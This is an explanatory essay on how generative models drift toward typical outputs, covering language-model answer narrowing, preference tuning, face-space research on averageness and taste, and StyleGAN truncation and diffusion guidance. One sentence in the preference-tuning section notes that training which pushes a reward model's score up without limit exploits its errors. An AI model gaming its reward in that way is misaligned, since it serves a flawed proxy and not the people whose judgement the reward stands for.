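# Regression toward prototypes in generative models and the loss of atypical preferences

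## What it means for a model to drift toward the typical

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples of text, images or sound and then produces more of the same kind. The prototype of a category is its central or most representative member, such as an average face or the stock answer to a question. Regression toward prototypes is a model's tendency to produce the typical case more often than it occurs in the data behind the model or than the people behind it would produce it. Critics worry that the output will be dull, and that a model that gives millions of users the typical answer may poorly serve people with uncommon tastes or values.

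In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name a tree in one word, eight times each. Several hundred trees would have been valid answers, but 95% of the replies were *oak*. When psychologists asked American students to list trees, around 2004, 31% of them began with oak. The comparison is loose, because the students wrote lists and the models gave single words, but the gap recurs. Across 20 categories, the models' favourite answer made up 69% of replies on average, compared with 36% for the students' favourite. Each reply of "oak" is reasonable on its own, so the pattern is visible only across many replies.

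### Mean, mode and variance

A count of this sort gives a distribution, which lists the possible answers and the share or probability of each. For numbers, the mean is the average, the mode is the most common value, and the variance is the average squared distance from the mean (the standard deviation is its square root). Words have a mode but no mean, and their spread needs another measure, such as how often two randomly drawn answers differ.

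"Toward the prototype" can therefore mean toward the mean or toward the mode, and these may be far apart. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, made up a hobby called "glubbing". In one experiment they gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 a list of weekly glubbing hours that clustered around 35 and 65, each with a standard deviation of 5. If the clusters are equal in size, the mean is 50 hours, which almost nobody glubs. A model drifting toward the mean would answer 50, while one drifting toward the mode would answer 35 or 65 and leave out the other group. Pictures are easy to blend, since software can average two faces, and a longer text can split the difference between two opinions. A one-word answer can only drift toward a mode, because no word names a tree halfway between an oak and a birch.

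The same researchers propose that models also drift toward the ideal. In the published version of their paper, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), they argue that a model's answers mix what is statistically normal with what the model represents as good. In the earlier version, they asked GPT-4 for the average amount of some activity, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the first number lay on the ideal side of the average. This is weak evidence because the first number was around 3 for many questions, including calories in a day (3.7) and the percentage of students who cheat in an exam (3.35). The ideal was often zero, so a small number would fall on the ideal side whatever caused it. The glubbing test, in which the researchers attached good or bad grades to long hours, is stronger evidence. They report that the sampled number moved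 toward the better grades.

### Where a model's distribution comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score z for each possible next token, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

τ is the temperature. At 1, the model samples tokens with the probabilities it learned. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones less so, and near 0 the model always picks the most likely token. If three one-token answers have learned probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%, a temperature of 0.3 changes these to about 91, 9 and 0.2%.

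*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the several stages of training that produce the learned probabilities. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the numbering of the year 2009. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token prediction on questions paired with good answers, so that the model learns to reply as an assistant.

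Preference tuning then changes which replies it gives. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to give any answer a score. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the high scorers. Some methods, among them direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model and learn from the comparisons themselves. Because a reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, training that pushes its score up without limit will exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) and maximise

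average reward − β · KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

Here KL is the log of the ratio between an output's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the original model, averaged over the tuned model's outputs. A large β keeps the model close to the original, along with whatever variety the original had, while a small β means the reward mostly determines what the model produces.

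### What a narrowed distribution loses

Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model how to spend a free evening. Of these, 600 would most like to eat out, 300 to see a film and 100 to stay at home in silence. The model has no information about who is asking, and it makes these suggestions in 90%, 9% and 1% of its replies, respectively. All three suggestions are sensible, and their order of frequency matches the population's. But two people would get different suggestions only 18% of the time, compared with 54% if the replies matched the population's proportions. People who prefer silence fare worst, because each would have to ask 69 times to have an even chance of seeing that suggestion at least once, compared with seven times if the replies were proportional.

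The argument for the narrow model is that it suggests more people's favourites when each person gets one suggestion. Proportional replies match the person's favourite in 46% of cases, the 90/9/1 model in 57%, and a model that always suggests eating out in 60%. A developer who counts satisfied users one reply at a time will therefore move toward the majority's answer. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that during training the reward improves and individual outputs score well, while the narrowing shows only in properties of the whole distribution, which the standard measurements leave out. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* gives much the same explanation for why the problem persists, since tuning makes the default answer better and casual users never see the whole body of output.

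A model that drifts toward the typical may still be able to give rare answers to users who know what to ask for. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found that the poems were repetitive for common forms and topics, but close to human poems in variety for especially unusual requests.

### Narrow, displaced, stereotyped or unresponsive

Complaints about typical output often conflate low variance, a shifted centre, demographic stereotypes and neglect of a minority's preferences. Low variance is easiest to establish when the correct distribution is known. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model returned 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100. When the request ruled out 42, the model returned 37 in 52% of calls.

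What is typical of a model's output may also differ from what is typical of the population. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models with prompts such as "Write a story". Just over half contained a lighthouse, and the name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in contemporary novels. The stories resemble one another, but their shared features are not typical of human fiction. Parikh's prompt for a country shows that models' typical answers can differ from people's without being less varied. Two thirds of the American students named the United States, but the models named it only twice in 820 answers. The models' answers included Japan, France and Canada, and were spread more evenly across countries than the students' answers.

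Stereotyping reduces variety within a group. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, treat a stereotype as a compressed average of a group's characteristics, and cite image generators that produced almost only scenes of poverty for prompts like "Ethiopian man with his house". The output of a model with this fault can still look varied overall if it differs between nationalities, even when everyone within a nationality is drawn alike.

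Whether a model neglects a minority's preferences depends on whom its outputs suit, so counting the outputs is not enough to tell. A model might write a thousand different stories that all suit the same majority's taste. An atypical preference is one that few people in the population hold, but what they prefer may be ordinary. The majority can also want something unusual, since most people want a password that nobody else has. Hamilton and Mimno point out that readers like surprising literature, which suggests that most of them would not choose the lighthouse keeper. A child who insists on the same lighthouse keeper every night has a rarer taste, and the model's most typical story satisfies it.

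Making outputs stranger does not necessarily serve people with unusual tastes. When Parikh asked 44 models to "Name an unusual fruit", 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan, which is of very little help to someone who likes medlars.

### The claim of "regression toward the mean"

Xie and Xie argue more broadly that generative models inherently produce less variance than the real world contains, which they call "regression toward the mean". In their first test, they asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 people in an American survey. Given only age, race and gender, it returned nearly the same figure for everyone with the same characteristics. The predictions spread out as the researchers added occupation and past income. In the second test, ChatGPT wrote abstracts for 2,000 scientific papers when given either the subject, the title, a summary or the full original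 abstract. The results approached the variety of the originals only when it was given the full abstract.

The income test proves less than it seems to. The variance of any quantity Y splits into two parts,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | c]) + E[Var(Y | c)]

where c is what the forecaster knows about each person. The first part is the spread between the averages of different groups, and the second is the spread within them. The best forecast, by squared error, is the group's average, so a perfect forecaster also keeps the first part and discards the second. ChatGPT received a request for predictions, and shrunken variance is what good predictions have. The abstracts are better evidence because there the task was to write. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, add a direct measurement: when language models rewrote people's texts, the variance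 in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50%.

Xie and Xie attribute the shrinkage to a model's finite number of parameters, which cannot represent the endless variety of individuals, and to temperatures below 1. Neither explanation is sufficient. A bell curve has only two parameters and can match the variance of any population, even though it misses everything else about the individuals in it. Parikh still got oak after requesting a temperature of 1, which applies no sharpening, although the test is imperfect because some services ignore the setting. Xie and Xie explain what disappears better than they explain why. A person's religious belief or private taste is a statistical residual, the part that group membership doesn't predict. A model can add random variation to its output without restoring any of these individual differences.

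Xie and Xie chose a name that already refers to a different statistical effect. Francis Galton found in the 1880s that unusually tall parents have children who are also tall on average, but only about two thirds as far above the norm. The effect follows from any imperfect correlation between two measurements, so unusually tall children also have parents who are, on average, less extreme than they are. It does not make a population more uniform. In 1933 the statistician Horace Secrist mistook the same effect in company profits for a general slide into mediocrity, although the spread of profit rates had hardly changed. Xie and Xie mean that the spread itself shrinks, and they keep the name in the peer-reviewed version of their article, *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* (2026). The two ideas are still related. If every real child were replaced with Galton's prediction for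 that child, the new generation would vary too little, and a model does something similar when it gives its best guess instead of a varied sample.

### The order of an investigation

Testing a model for these faults first requires choosing a space, meaning a rule for how far apart two outputs are, and a centre within it. Without that choice, "closer to the typical" has no definite meaning. For faces, psychologists already have such a space, called face space, in which similar faces lie close together. The next step is to measure both the spread and the position of the outputs against a stated baseline, such as human answers or the base model.

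If the outputs are narrow or displaced, the cause may lie in the data, the sampling temperature or preference tuning. Possible causes in preference tuning include typicality bias (raters favour familiar text) and preference collapse (a majority preference becomes a near-certain output). A remedy for one of these causes may not address another.

Someone has to choose a standard for how the model should represent the 100 people who wanted silence, because measurements alone can't settle it. The standard could require that one answer set out every reasonable view, that the model take up a particular view on request, or that its answers match the population's shares. The 90/9/1 model fails the first standard because it makes only one suggestion per reply, and the third because its shares differ from the population's. It might still meet the second by answering as someone who loves silence when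 asked. Investigators need to have a standard before they can test whether minority preferences survive, correct the prompts, sampling or training, and measure again.

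## What face research shows about averages and individual taste

Psychologists can compute an average human face, measure how much any other face differs from it, and ask people which of the two they prefer. They can also ask many people about the same faces and measure how much their answers vary, which an average rating doesn't show.

### Face space

In *A Unified Account of the Effects of Distinctiveness, Inversion, and Race* (1991), Valentine proposed that people mentally represent each face as a point in a space of many dimensions. A dimension can be anything that helps to tell faces apart, such as the height of the head or the distance between the eyes, and he did not specify how many dimensions there are. Similar faces lie close together, and the centre is the population's average on every dimension. Valentine assumed that faces follow a bell curve on each dimension, so they are densest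 near the centre and sparser further away. Faces near the centre look typical, and faces far from it look distinctive.

The theory explains two findings that seem to conflict. People recognise distinctive faces faster and more accurately than typical ones, but when sorting real faces from jumbled ones, they take longer to classify a distinctive face as a face. Valentine (1999), in *Face-Space Models of Face Recognition*, explains both by how many known faces resemble the one being seen. A typical face resembles many others, so a small error in perceiving it can lead to confusion with someone else's, while a distinctive face has few similar faces to be confused with. But resembling many known faces makes it easier to classify something as a face. The theory also implies that turning faces upside down, which makes perception less accurate, should harm recognition of typical faces more than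 of distinctive ones. Valentine's experiments confirmed this for both strangers' and famous faces.

Nobody knows which dimensions people use to represent faces, so researchers use physical measurements instead. Davidenko (2007) described silhouettes of faces in profile with 20 numbers each, and found that people judged silhouettes farther from the centre of this 20-dimensional space to be more distinctive.

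Diagrams of face space usually show two dimensions, which makes typical faces seem more common than they are. If faces vary independently on d dimensions, each with standard deviation σ, the usual distance from the centre is about σ√d. With two dimensions, 39% of faces lie within one standard deviation of the centre. With 20 dimensions, the usual distance is about 4.5 standard deviations, and only about two faces in ten billion lie within one standard deviation. Twenty is a realistic number, since Valentine, Lewis and Hills (2014) report an estimate of 15 to 22 in *Face-space*, a review of research on the theory. Faces are still densest at the centre, but hardly anyone is average in every respect, so a generator that always produced the most probable face would produce one that almost nobody has.

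### Norms and exemplars

Valentine offered two versions of the theory. In the norm-based version, people store an average face (the norm) and code every other face by its direction and distance from the norm. The direction identifies the person, and the distance gives the face's distinctiveness. In the exemplar-based version, people store only the individual faces they have seen, and a face is distinctive if few stored faces lie near it.

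Both versions imply that distinctive faces are easier to recognise and can explain why a caricature might be easier to recognise than an accurate portrait. Software makes a caricature by measuring landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, comparing them with their average positions, and enlarging every difference by, say, 30 or 50%. On the norm-based account, the caricature lies in the same direction from the average face but farther away, which makes the identity clearer. On the exemplar-based account, the caricature moves away from the stored face it depicts but also from rival faces, which can make it easier to recognise overall.

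Both versions also predict that people will have trouble with faces from an unfamiliar ethnic group. People tune their dimensions to the differences among the faces they know, and those dimensions may not separate members of another group well. The unfamiliar faces then form a tight cluster away from the centre. They are hard to tell apart in the norm-based version because they lie in much the same direction from the norm, and in the exemplar-based version because they have too many close neighbours.

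The prediction about caricatures has the weakest support. Valentine and colleagues note that the strongest results came from line drawings or brief glimpses. Kaufmann and Schweinberger found no advantage for caricatures in 2008, and in 2009 Allen, Brady and Tredoux found an advantage for anti-caricatures, which shrink a face's differences from the average. The effect of ethnicity is better established, although exposure alone does not remove it. Chiroro and Valentine found in 1995 that people learned to recognise faces from another group only when their social lives required it, and that those who learned became slightly worse at recognising faces from their own group.

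Researchers have not settled whether people code faces relative to an average face, or norm. *Coding spatial variations in faces and Simple shapes* (Rhodes, 1998) compared recognition of caricatures, anti-caricatures and sideways distortions, and the results favoured coding without a norm. Later experiments seemed to favour a norm. In one, people looked at an "anti-face", which lies on the opposite side of the average from a particular person's face. Afterwards they could identify that person from a weaker likeness, with a threshold 12.5% lower. But Ross and co-workers have since reproduced such after-effects in a computer model without a norm.

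Typicality can be measured by distance from the norm or by number of neighbours. For faces, the two measures give mostly the same results because faces form a single cluster, but they differ when a population has several clusters. In the glubbing example, the mean of 50 hours is the most typical value by distance from the norm but among the least typical by number of neighbours. Anyone measuring the typicality of a model's outputs therefore has to choose between the two.

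### Composite faces

Francis Galton, who described regression toward the mean, also made averaged faces by projecting many portraits onto one piece of film to see what the typical criminal looked like. According to Humboldt FaceLab's *The 'Averageness Hypothesis' of attractiveness*, his colleagues agreed that the blends tended to be more attractive than the individual portraits.

Langlois and Roggman (1990), in *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, digitised 192 photographs of young adults, in three male and three female samples, and averaged the pixels of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 faces of the same sex. About 300 judges rated the composites and the original photographs on a five-point scale. They found the composites more attractive than almost all of the faces that went into them, and gave steadily higher ratings to composites made from more faces.

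Adding faces to a composite brings it closer to the population average. A composite of n randomly chosen faces lies at about 1/√n of a single face's usual distance from that average, which is 71% for two faces and 18% for 32. The ratings therefore rose as the composites got closer to the average.

Averaging also smooths the skin and makes a face more symmetrical, and people might like composites for either reason. *Are Average Facial Configurations Attractive Only Because of Their Symmetry?* found that averageness still affected ratings when every image was perfectly symmetrical, so symmetry can't be the whole explanation. In *Averageness, Exaggeration, and Facial Attractiveness*, Rhodes and Tremewan (1996) used line drawings, which have no skin to smooth, and still found that attractiveness increased with averageness.

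### The average face is not the most attractive

Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994), in *Facial shape and judgements of female attractiveness*, asked whether people prefer some faces to the average. One group of participants rated photographs of 60 young women from 1 to 7. The researchers then made an average of all 60 faces, an average of the 15 highest rated, and a third face that exaggerated the differences in shape between the two. A new group preferred the average of the 15 to the average of all 60, and liked the exaggerated face most, although it was the least average of the three. Japanese and Caucasian observers had preferences in the same direction.

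Rhodes and Tremewan found that caricatures were not attractive. This is compatible with the results of Perrett and colleagues because the two teams exaggerated faces in different ways. An ordinary caricature exaggerates whatever is unusual about one person, including a crooked nose, while Perrett and colleagues exaggerated only what distinguished well-liked faces from the rest.

A simple equation shows how closeness to the average and direction can both matter. Let x_i be a face's position on dimension i, with the average at zero, and suppose that

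rating = a + Σ b_i x_i − c Σ x_i²

The last term lowers the rating as a face moves away from the average in any direction, while the middle term raises it when the face moves in directions people like. If every b_i is zero, the average face gets the highest rating. Otherwise the highest-rated face is at x_i = b_i / 2c, some distance from the average, and a large move in a random direction still lowers the rating.

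In *Dissociating averageness and attractiveness* (2007), DeBruine, Jones and colleagues ran five experiments to test whether faces are attractive because they seem normal. They used ratings and visual adaptation, in which looking at one type of face for a while makes similar faces seem more normal. If people liked faces for seeming normal, judgements of attractiveness and normality should have shifted in the same way. They shifted differently, and the researchers concluded that some features are attractive even though they are not average.

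Said and Todorov (2011), in *A Statistical Model of Facial Attractiveness*, estimated how attractiveness depends on a face's position along 50 dimensions of shape, colour and shading. Twenty male and 20 female students rated computer-generated faces of the opposite sex. Both sexes found average faces attractive, but the most average were not the most attractive, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *I Like Your Face—but why?* Women, for example, preferred men's faces with masculine colouring and a feminine shape. Averageness and sexual dimorphism (how masculine or feminine a face looks) together explained only about 5% of the variance in the attractiveness of women's faces, according to Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A data driven test for cross cultural differences in face preferences*. With so few raters and only artificial faces, the exact percentage may not carry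 over to real ones. Still, closeness to the average is a weak predictor of what people like best, even if averaging a face reliably improves it.

### Shared and private taste

These studies mostly analyse average ratings, which combine people who may disagree. The psychologist Hönekopp introduced a way to measure the disagreement in 2006, by having people rate every face twice. The method splits each rating into parts:

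rating = overall mean + face + rater + (rater × face) + noise

The face term is shared taste, or how much everyone likes a given face. The rater term is how generously a person scores faces in general. The rater × face term is private taste, or one person's own liking for one face. Without the second rating, private taste would be indistinguishable from noise. Hönekopp found that shared and private taste contributed about equally to judgements of faces.

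Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to 100 men's faces and 100 abstract artworks. Ninety-five women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, rated everything on a seven-point scale and returned a week later to do it again. Half of them followed their own taste, and their ratings varied for these reasons:

| Source of variation | Faces | Abstract art |
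|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 44.7% | 15.9% |
| Private taste | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Raters' general generosity | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Noise and differences between sessions | 19.7% | 24.4% |

With noise and generosity excluded, private taste accounts for 36% of the variance in taste for faces and 74% for abstract art. Counting generosity as private taste raises these figures to 44% and 79%. If tastes follow a bell curve, the first pair of figures implies that two of the women would agree on the more attractive of two randomly chosen faces about 72% of the time, and on the better of two artworks about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

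A common check on rating data conceals this disagreement. Cronbach's alpha measures how reliable a group's average ratings are, and it was above 0.98 for faces and 0.92 for the artworks. Yet any two women's ratings of the artworks had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Alpha depends on the number of raters n as well as on their average correlation r:

α = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

With 47 raters and an average correlation of 0.2 between any two of them, Cronbach's alpha is 0.92. The group's average rating is very stable, but it is still a poor guide to what any one member likes.

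The other half of the women rated what they thought people in general would like. Private taste's share fell from 36% to 27% for faces and from 74% to 68% for art. A developer who asks raters what users would like, instead of what the raters themselves like, may therefore lose some individual variation before any ratings are averaged.

These percentages depend on how varied the items are. Leder and colleagues chose faces that ranged widely in attractiveness because raters agree less when faces are similarly attractive. A model's raters often choose among outputs of similar quality, where private taste could account for more than 36%. The researchers tested only young heterosexual women and gave no margins of error.

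Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer led a study of facial preferences in 35,000 volunteers, including 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of fraternal twins, according to Boston Magazine's *Facial Preference Study Says Beauty Really Is in the Eye*. They estimate that two people's preferences agree about 50% of the time, and Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports that even identical twins differ. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to experiences unique to each person.

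### Familiar faces and trust

Experience also affects which average people find attractive. In 2007, Coren Apicella and co-workers showed averaged faces to the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Hadza raters preferred averaged Hadza faces to individual ones, but had no preference for averaged European faces. European raters found both kinds of average attractive, which Apicella attributed to their wider experience of faces. In *Locating attractiveness in the face space*, too, closeness to an average made a face more attractive only when the average came from the face's own group. However, in *Attractiveness of own-race, other-race, and mixed-race faces*, Caucasian and Japanese participants both rated a mixed-race composite highest. The researchers suggest that participants were responding more to signs of health than to closeness to a prototype.

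Ratings of trustworthiness seem to follow typicality more closely than ratings of attractiveness do. In *What Is Typical Is Good* (2015), Sofer, Dotsch and colleagues showed people a series of faces that ran through the typical face toward a highly attractive one. Trustworthiness peaked around the typical face, while attractiveness kept rising beyond it. In 2017 the same group blended a typical Japanese face with a typical Israeli one, and raters in each country trusted the face typical of their own country more.

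Even brief exposure can shift these judgements. In *Visual adaptation to masculine and feminine faces influences generalized preferences* (2006), Buckingham, DeBruine and colleagues found that recently seen faces affected people's preferences and their perceptions of trustworthiness. Cooper and co-authors propose that a lifetime of seeing faces works similarly, with people coming to like average faces through shared experience and differing in taste because of personal experience. The evidence for this is indirect, since researchers do not control which faces children grow up seeing. If familiarity has the same effect on people who rate text, their trust in a stock answer may reflect what they have read before as well as the answer's quality.

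### Applying the results to generated outputs

Whether a generative model's output has drifted toward the typical depends on which population's average it is compared with, so anyone measuring drift should name that population. For example, a generated portrait of a Hadza woman could be closer to the European average than real Hadza faces are, and further from the Hadza average. Similarly, a story can be typical of a model's training data but unusual among the stories its users write.

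The measurer should test direction as well as distance. If m is the average position of the baseline, y is the average position of the model's outputs, and u is a vector of length 1 pointing from m toward what raters like best, then |y − m| measures how far the outputs have moved, and (y − m) · u measures how much of that movement is toward the raters' favourites. The exaggerated face of Perrett and colleagues would score high on both. A model that produced only the average face would score zero on both, so the measurer also needs the spread of the outputs to detect this collapse.

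Finally, a mean rating does not show what each individual prefers. If two faces differed by half a point in their mean ratings on the seven-point scale, about a third of the women would prefer the face with the lower mean, given the variances that Leder and colleagues measured and again assuming a bell curve. For two artworks with the same gap, the figure is 38%. To identify these people, researchers need each rater's own scores for the same items, collected at least twice.

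A blend of two faces is a possible face, and often an attractive one, but the midpoint between two moral views may be a view that nobody holds. If half of a population thinks that the state should execute murderers and half thinks that it never should, the average answer on a seven-point scale would be 4, which normally indicates indifference, even though everyone feels strongly. Averaging people's conclusions also discards their reasons.

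In face space, each point is a face, and the tastes belong to raters outside the space, so someone with an ordinary face may like unusual ones. On a map of opinions, each point is what a person believes, so moving it toward the centre misrepresents that person. The exemplar-based meaning of typicality is therefore safer for opinions, because it depends on how many people hold a view close to the model's answer, regardless of how close that answer is to the average.

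## Testing whether generated faces and pictures are closer to the average

Faces are a good place to start testing image generators because psychologists' methods for measuring real faces also work on generated ones. The results depend on the sampling method, since two common methods are designed to reduce variety in order to improve quality.

### Truncation

StyleGAN, a face generator from the chip maker Nvidia, is a generative adversarial network (GAN). One network turns random numbers into pictures, a second learns to tell those pictures from real photographs, and the first improves by fooling the second. In StyleGAN the random numbers first become a list of 512 numbers, w, which largely determines how the face looks. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, adjust w before the network makes the picture:

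w' = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average of w over many random draws, and the user chooses ψ. At ψ = 0.7, every w moves 30% of the way toward w̄, which leaves the average unchanged but reduces the variance to 0.7², or 49%, of its original value. At ψ = 0, every face becomes the same "mean" face.

Engineers use this truncation trick because a generator learns rare kinds of face from few examples and tends to produce them badly. Truncation removes many of the bad pictures, but it also removes the unusual faces. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023) reports the effect on StyleGAN2, a later version, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID means a closer match. The FID rose from about 37 without truncation to about 81 at ψ = 0.5, so the truncated set resembled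 the real pictures less, even though each face may look better.

The choice of average matters when the training data contain several groups. Suppose that 70% of the training faces belong to one group and 30% to another. The overall average lies closer to the larger group, so truncation at 0.7 moves the smaller group's average 21% of the way toward the larger group's, but moves the larger group's average only 9% of the way toward the smaller group's. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) describes a similar problem in a generator that makes paintings on request. When the researchers asked for flower paintings and truncated toward the average of all paintings, the flowers gradually disappeared from the pictures. Truncating toward the average flower painting avoided this.

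### Guidance

Diffusion models, which many newer image generators use, start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, a network estimates how much of the picture is noise. Simply reducing the randomness makes the pictures blurry, so developers needed another way to trade variety for quality. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, make two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference:

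guided estimate = (1 + g) × estimate with prompt − g × estimate without prompt

The number g is the strength of the guidance, and g = 0 means none. If the estimates were perfect, the method would aim for pictures x with probabilities proportional to

p(x | prompt) × p(prompt | x)^g

The second factor is the probability that an observer would give the prompt after seeing only the picture, so guidance favours pictures that are easy to recognise as what the prompt asked for. Suppose 60% of pictures captioned "a doctor" show a white coat and 40% show ordinary clothes, and an observer would give "doctor" a probability of 90% on seeing the coat and 30% on seeing the ordinary clothes. The formula then gives white coats in 82% of pictures at g = 1 and 98% at g = 3.

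Truncation pulls pictures toward the overall average, but guidance can move them away from it while making them more typical of their category. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three bell-shaped clusters of points, each standing for a category. As they strengthened the guidance, each cluster became more concentrated and moved away from the other two. In a one-dimensional version where a category and all the pictures together have bell-shaped distributions with variances of 1 and 2, guidance at g = 1 reduces the category's variance to 0.67 and moves its average a third farther from the overall average. A strongly guided picture of a doctor can therefore be very typical of doctors but very atypical of people in general. Similarly, the exaggerated face made by Perrett and colleagues was less average than the faces it was based on.

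A little guidance can make the set of pictures more realistic. When Ho and Salimans generated images of the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the FID fell from 7.3 without guidance to 2.4 at g = 0.3. It then rose to 21.5 at g = 4, although a score that is higher for easily recognised pictures kept improving. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) also reports that variety fell in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the guidance setting rose from 3.5 to 7.5. Ho and Salimans warn that losing variety may do harm where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

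### Faces from GANs

Nightingale and Farid (2022) showed people real faces and faces generated by StyleGAN2. According to *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026), 315 participants told the two apart with 48.2% accuracy, no better than chance, and 223 participants in another experiment rated the generated faces 7.7% more trustworthy. People tend to trust typical faces, so the ratings suggest that the generated faces were more average, but they are only indirect evidence.

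Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, separated the same data by race. Participants judged White generated faces to be human 69.5% of the time, compared with 52.2% for real White faces. For other faces, the rates were nearly the same (50.5% and 51.3%). The researchers attribute this to StyleGAN2's training photographs, about 69% of which showed White people. In a new experiment with only White faces, 124 White Americans again judged more of the generated faces to be human (65.9%, compared with 51.1% of the real ones).

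Miller and colleagues then asked another 610 people to rate the White faces on one of 14 qualities, without telling them that some were artificial. One quality was how much each face would stand out in a crowd, a measure of averageness. The generated faces stood out less than the real ones and seemed more familiar, more attractive and less memorable. But averageness did not explain why people had taken them for human. The best explanations were that the faces looked well proportioned and familiar and were less memorable.

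In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues (2026) tested 36 super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and 89 controls. The generated faces again came from StyleGAN2, according to *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025). Neural networks built to identify people placed the generated faces closer to the centre of face space than the real ones. The super-recognizers were more likely to call a face artificial if it was near the centre, but the controls were not.

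The ratings and neural networks agree, which is good evidence that the StyleGAN2 faces in these studies were more average. It is weaker evidence about StyleGAN2's output in general, because both teams used faces without obvious defects. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) confirms that Dunn and colleagues removed flawed images beforehand. A GAN makes more mistakes on unusual faces, so removing its mistakes by hand probably makes the remaining faces more average, much as truncation does.

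Another test is memory, because typical faces should be harder to remember. Sulimani and colleagues used White faces from Generated Photos, a website that sells artificial portraits, and cropped all the pictures to hide the hair and outline. Participants saw a series of faces and later picked the one they had seen from each pair. They recognised 72.9% of the generated faces and 66.6% of the real ones, which seems to contradict the idea that generated faces are more typical.

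The result reversed when both faces in a pair were of the same kind, with accuracy of 65.5% for generated faces and 74.8% for real ones. In mixed pairs, people were right 79.8% of the time if they had seen the generated face before, but only 58.2% if they had seen the real one, so they chose the generated face about 61% of the time. Much of the apparent memory advantage for generated faces may therefore be a tendency to find them familiar. In same-kind pairs, where this tendency cannot favour either face, the results fit the view that generated faces resemble one another more than real ones do.

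### Faces from a diffusion model

*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports different results with Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. In the study, 172 young adults saw 20 real and 20 generated faces of Black, East Asian, South Asian and White people. They judged about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the generated faces to be real. On a five-point scale for how much a face would stand out in a crowd, the real faces scored 3.05 and the generated faces 3.18, so the generated faces seemed slightly less average.

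A gap of 0.13 points is small for so few faces. The researchers' statistical test shows that these participants would probably rate these 40 faces the same way again, but not that another 40 faces would give the same result. If the average scores of individual faces have a standard deviation of half a point, the means of two random sets of 20 real faces would differ by at least 0.13 points about 40% of the time.

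Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, used a larger set of 1,200 faces: 400 real, 400 from StyleGAN2 and 400 from Firefly. They used software to locate 478 landmarks on each face, computed an average real face for each gender within the same four ethnic groups, and measured how far every face was from its group's average. StyleGAN2's faces were about 13% closer to that average than the real faces were, and Firefly's were about 11% closer. Each real face had contributed to its group's average, which made the real faces measure slightly closer to it, so the true differences may be a little larger.

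The researchers also used existing data on whether people thought each face was real and how trustworthy they found it. Averageness did not significantly affect how accurately people classified faces as real or generated in any of the 24 combinations of source, gender and ethnic group. People rated faces closer to the average as more trustworthy in 10 combinations and less trustworthy in one, real East Asian men. The effect was strongest for White women generated by StyleGAN2, whose trustworthiness ratings rose by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation increase in averageness.

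### Generator, ethnicity or measure

| Study | Generator | Measure of averageness | Generated faces compared with real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | Ratings of how much a face stands out | More average |
| Dunn and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | Position in face-identification networks | More average |
| Ivory and colleagues | Firefly | Ratings of how much a face stands out | Slightly less average |
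| Ivory and Nightingale | StyleGAN2 and Firefly | Distance between facial landmarks | Both more average |

The generator alone does not explain why the Firefly faces seemed less average in one study. Both Firefly studies took their generated faces from the same collection, and when measured by landmarks, those faces were almost as average as StyleGAN2's. Ivory and Nightingale suggest that truncation makes GAN faces artificially typical, while diffusion models produce more natural variety. Truncation can't be the whole cause, though, because the two generators did not differ significantly in averageness. Guidance can also narrow a diffusion model's output, and neither study reports the guidance setting.

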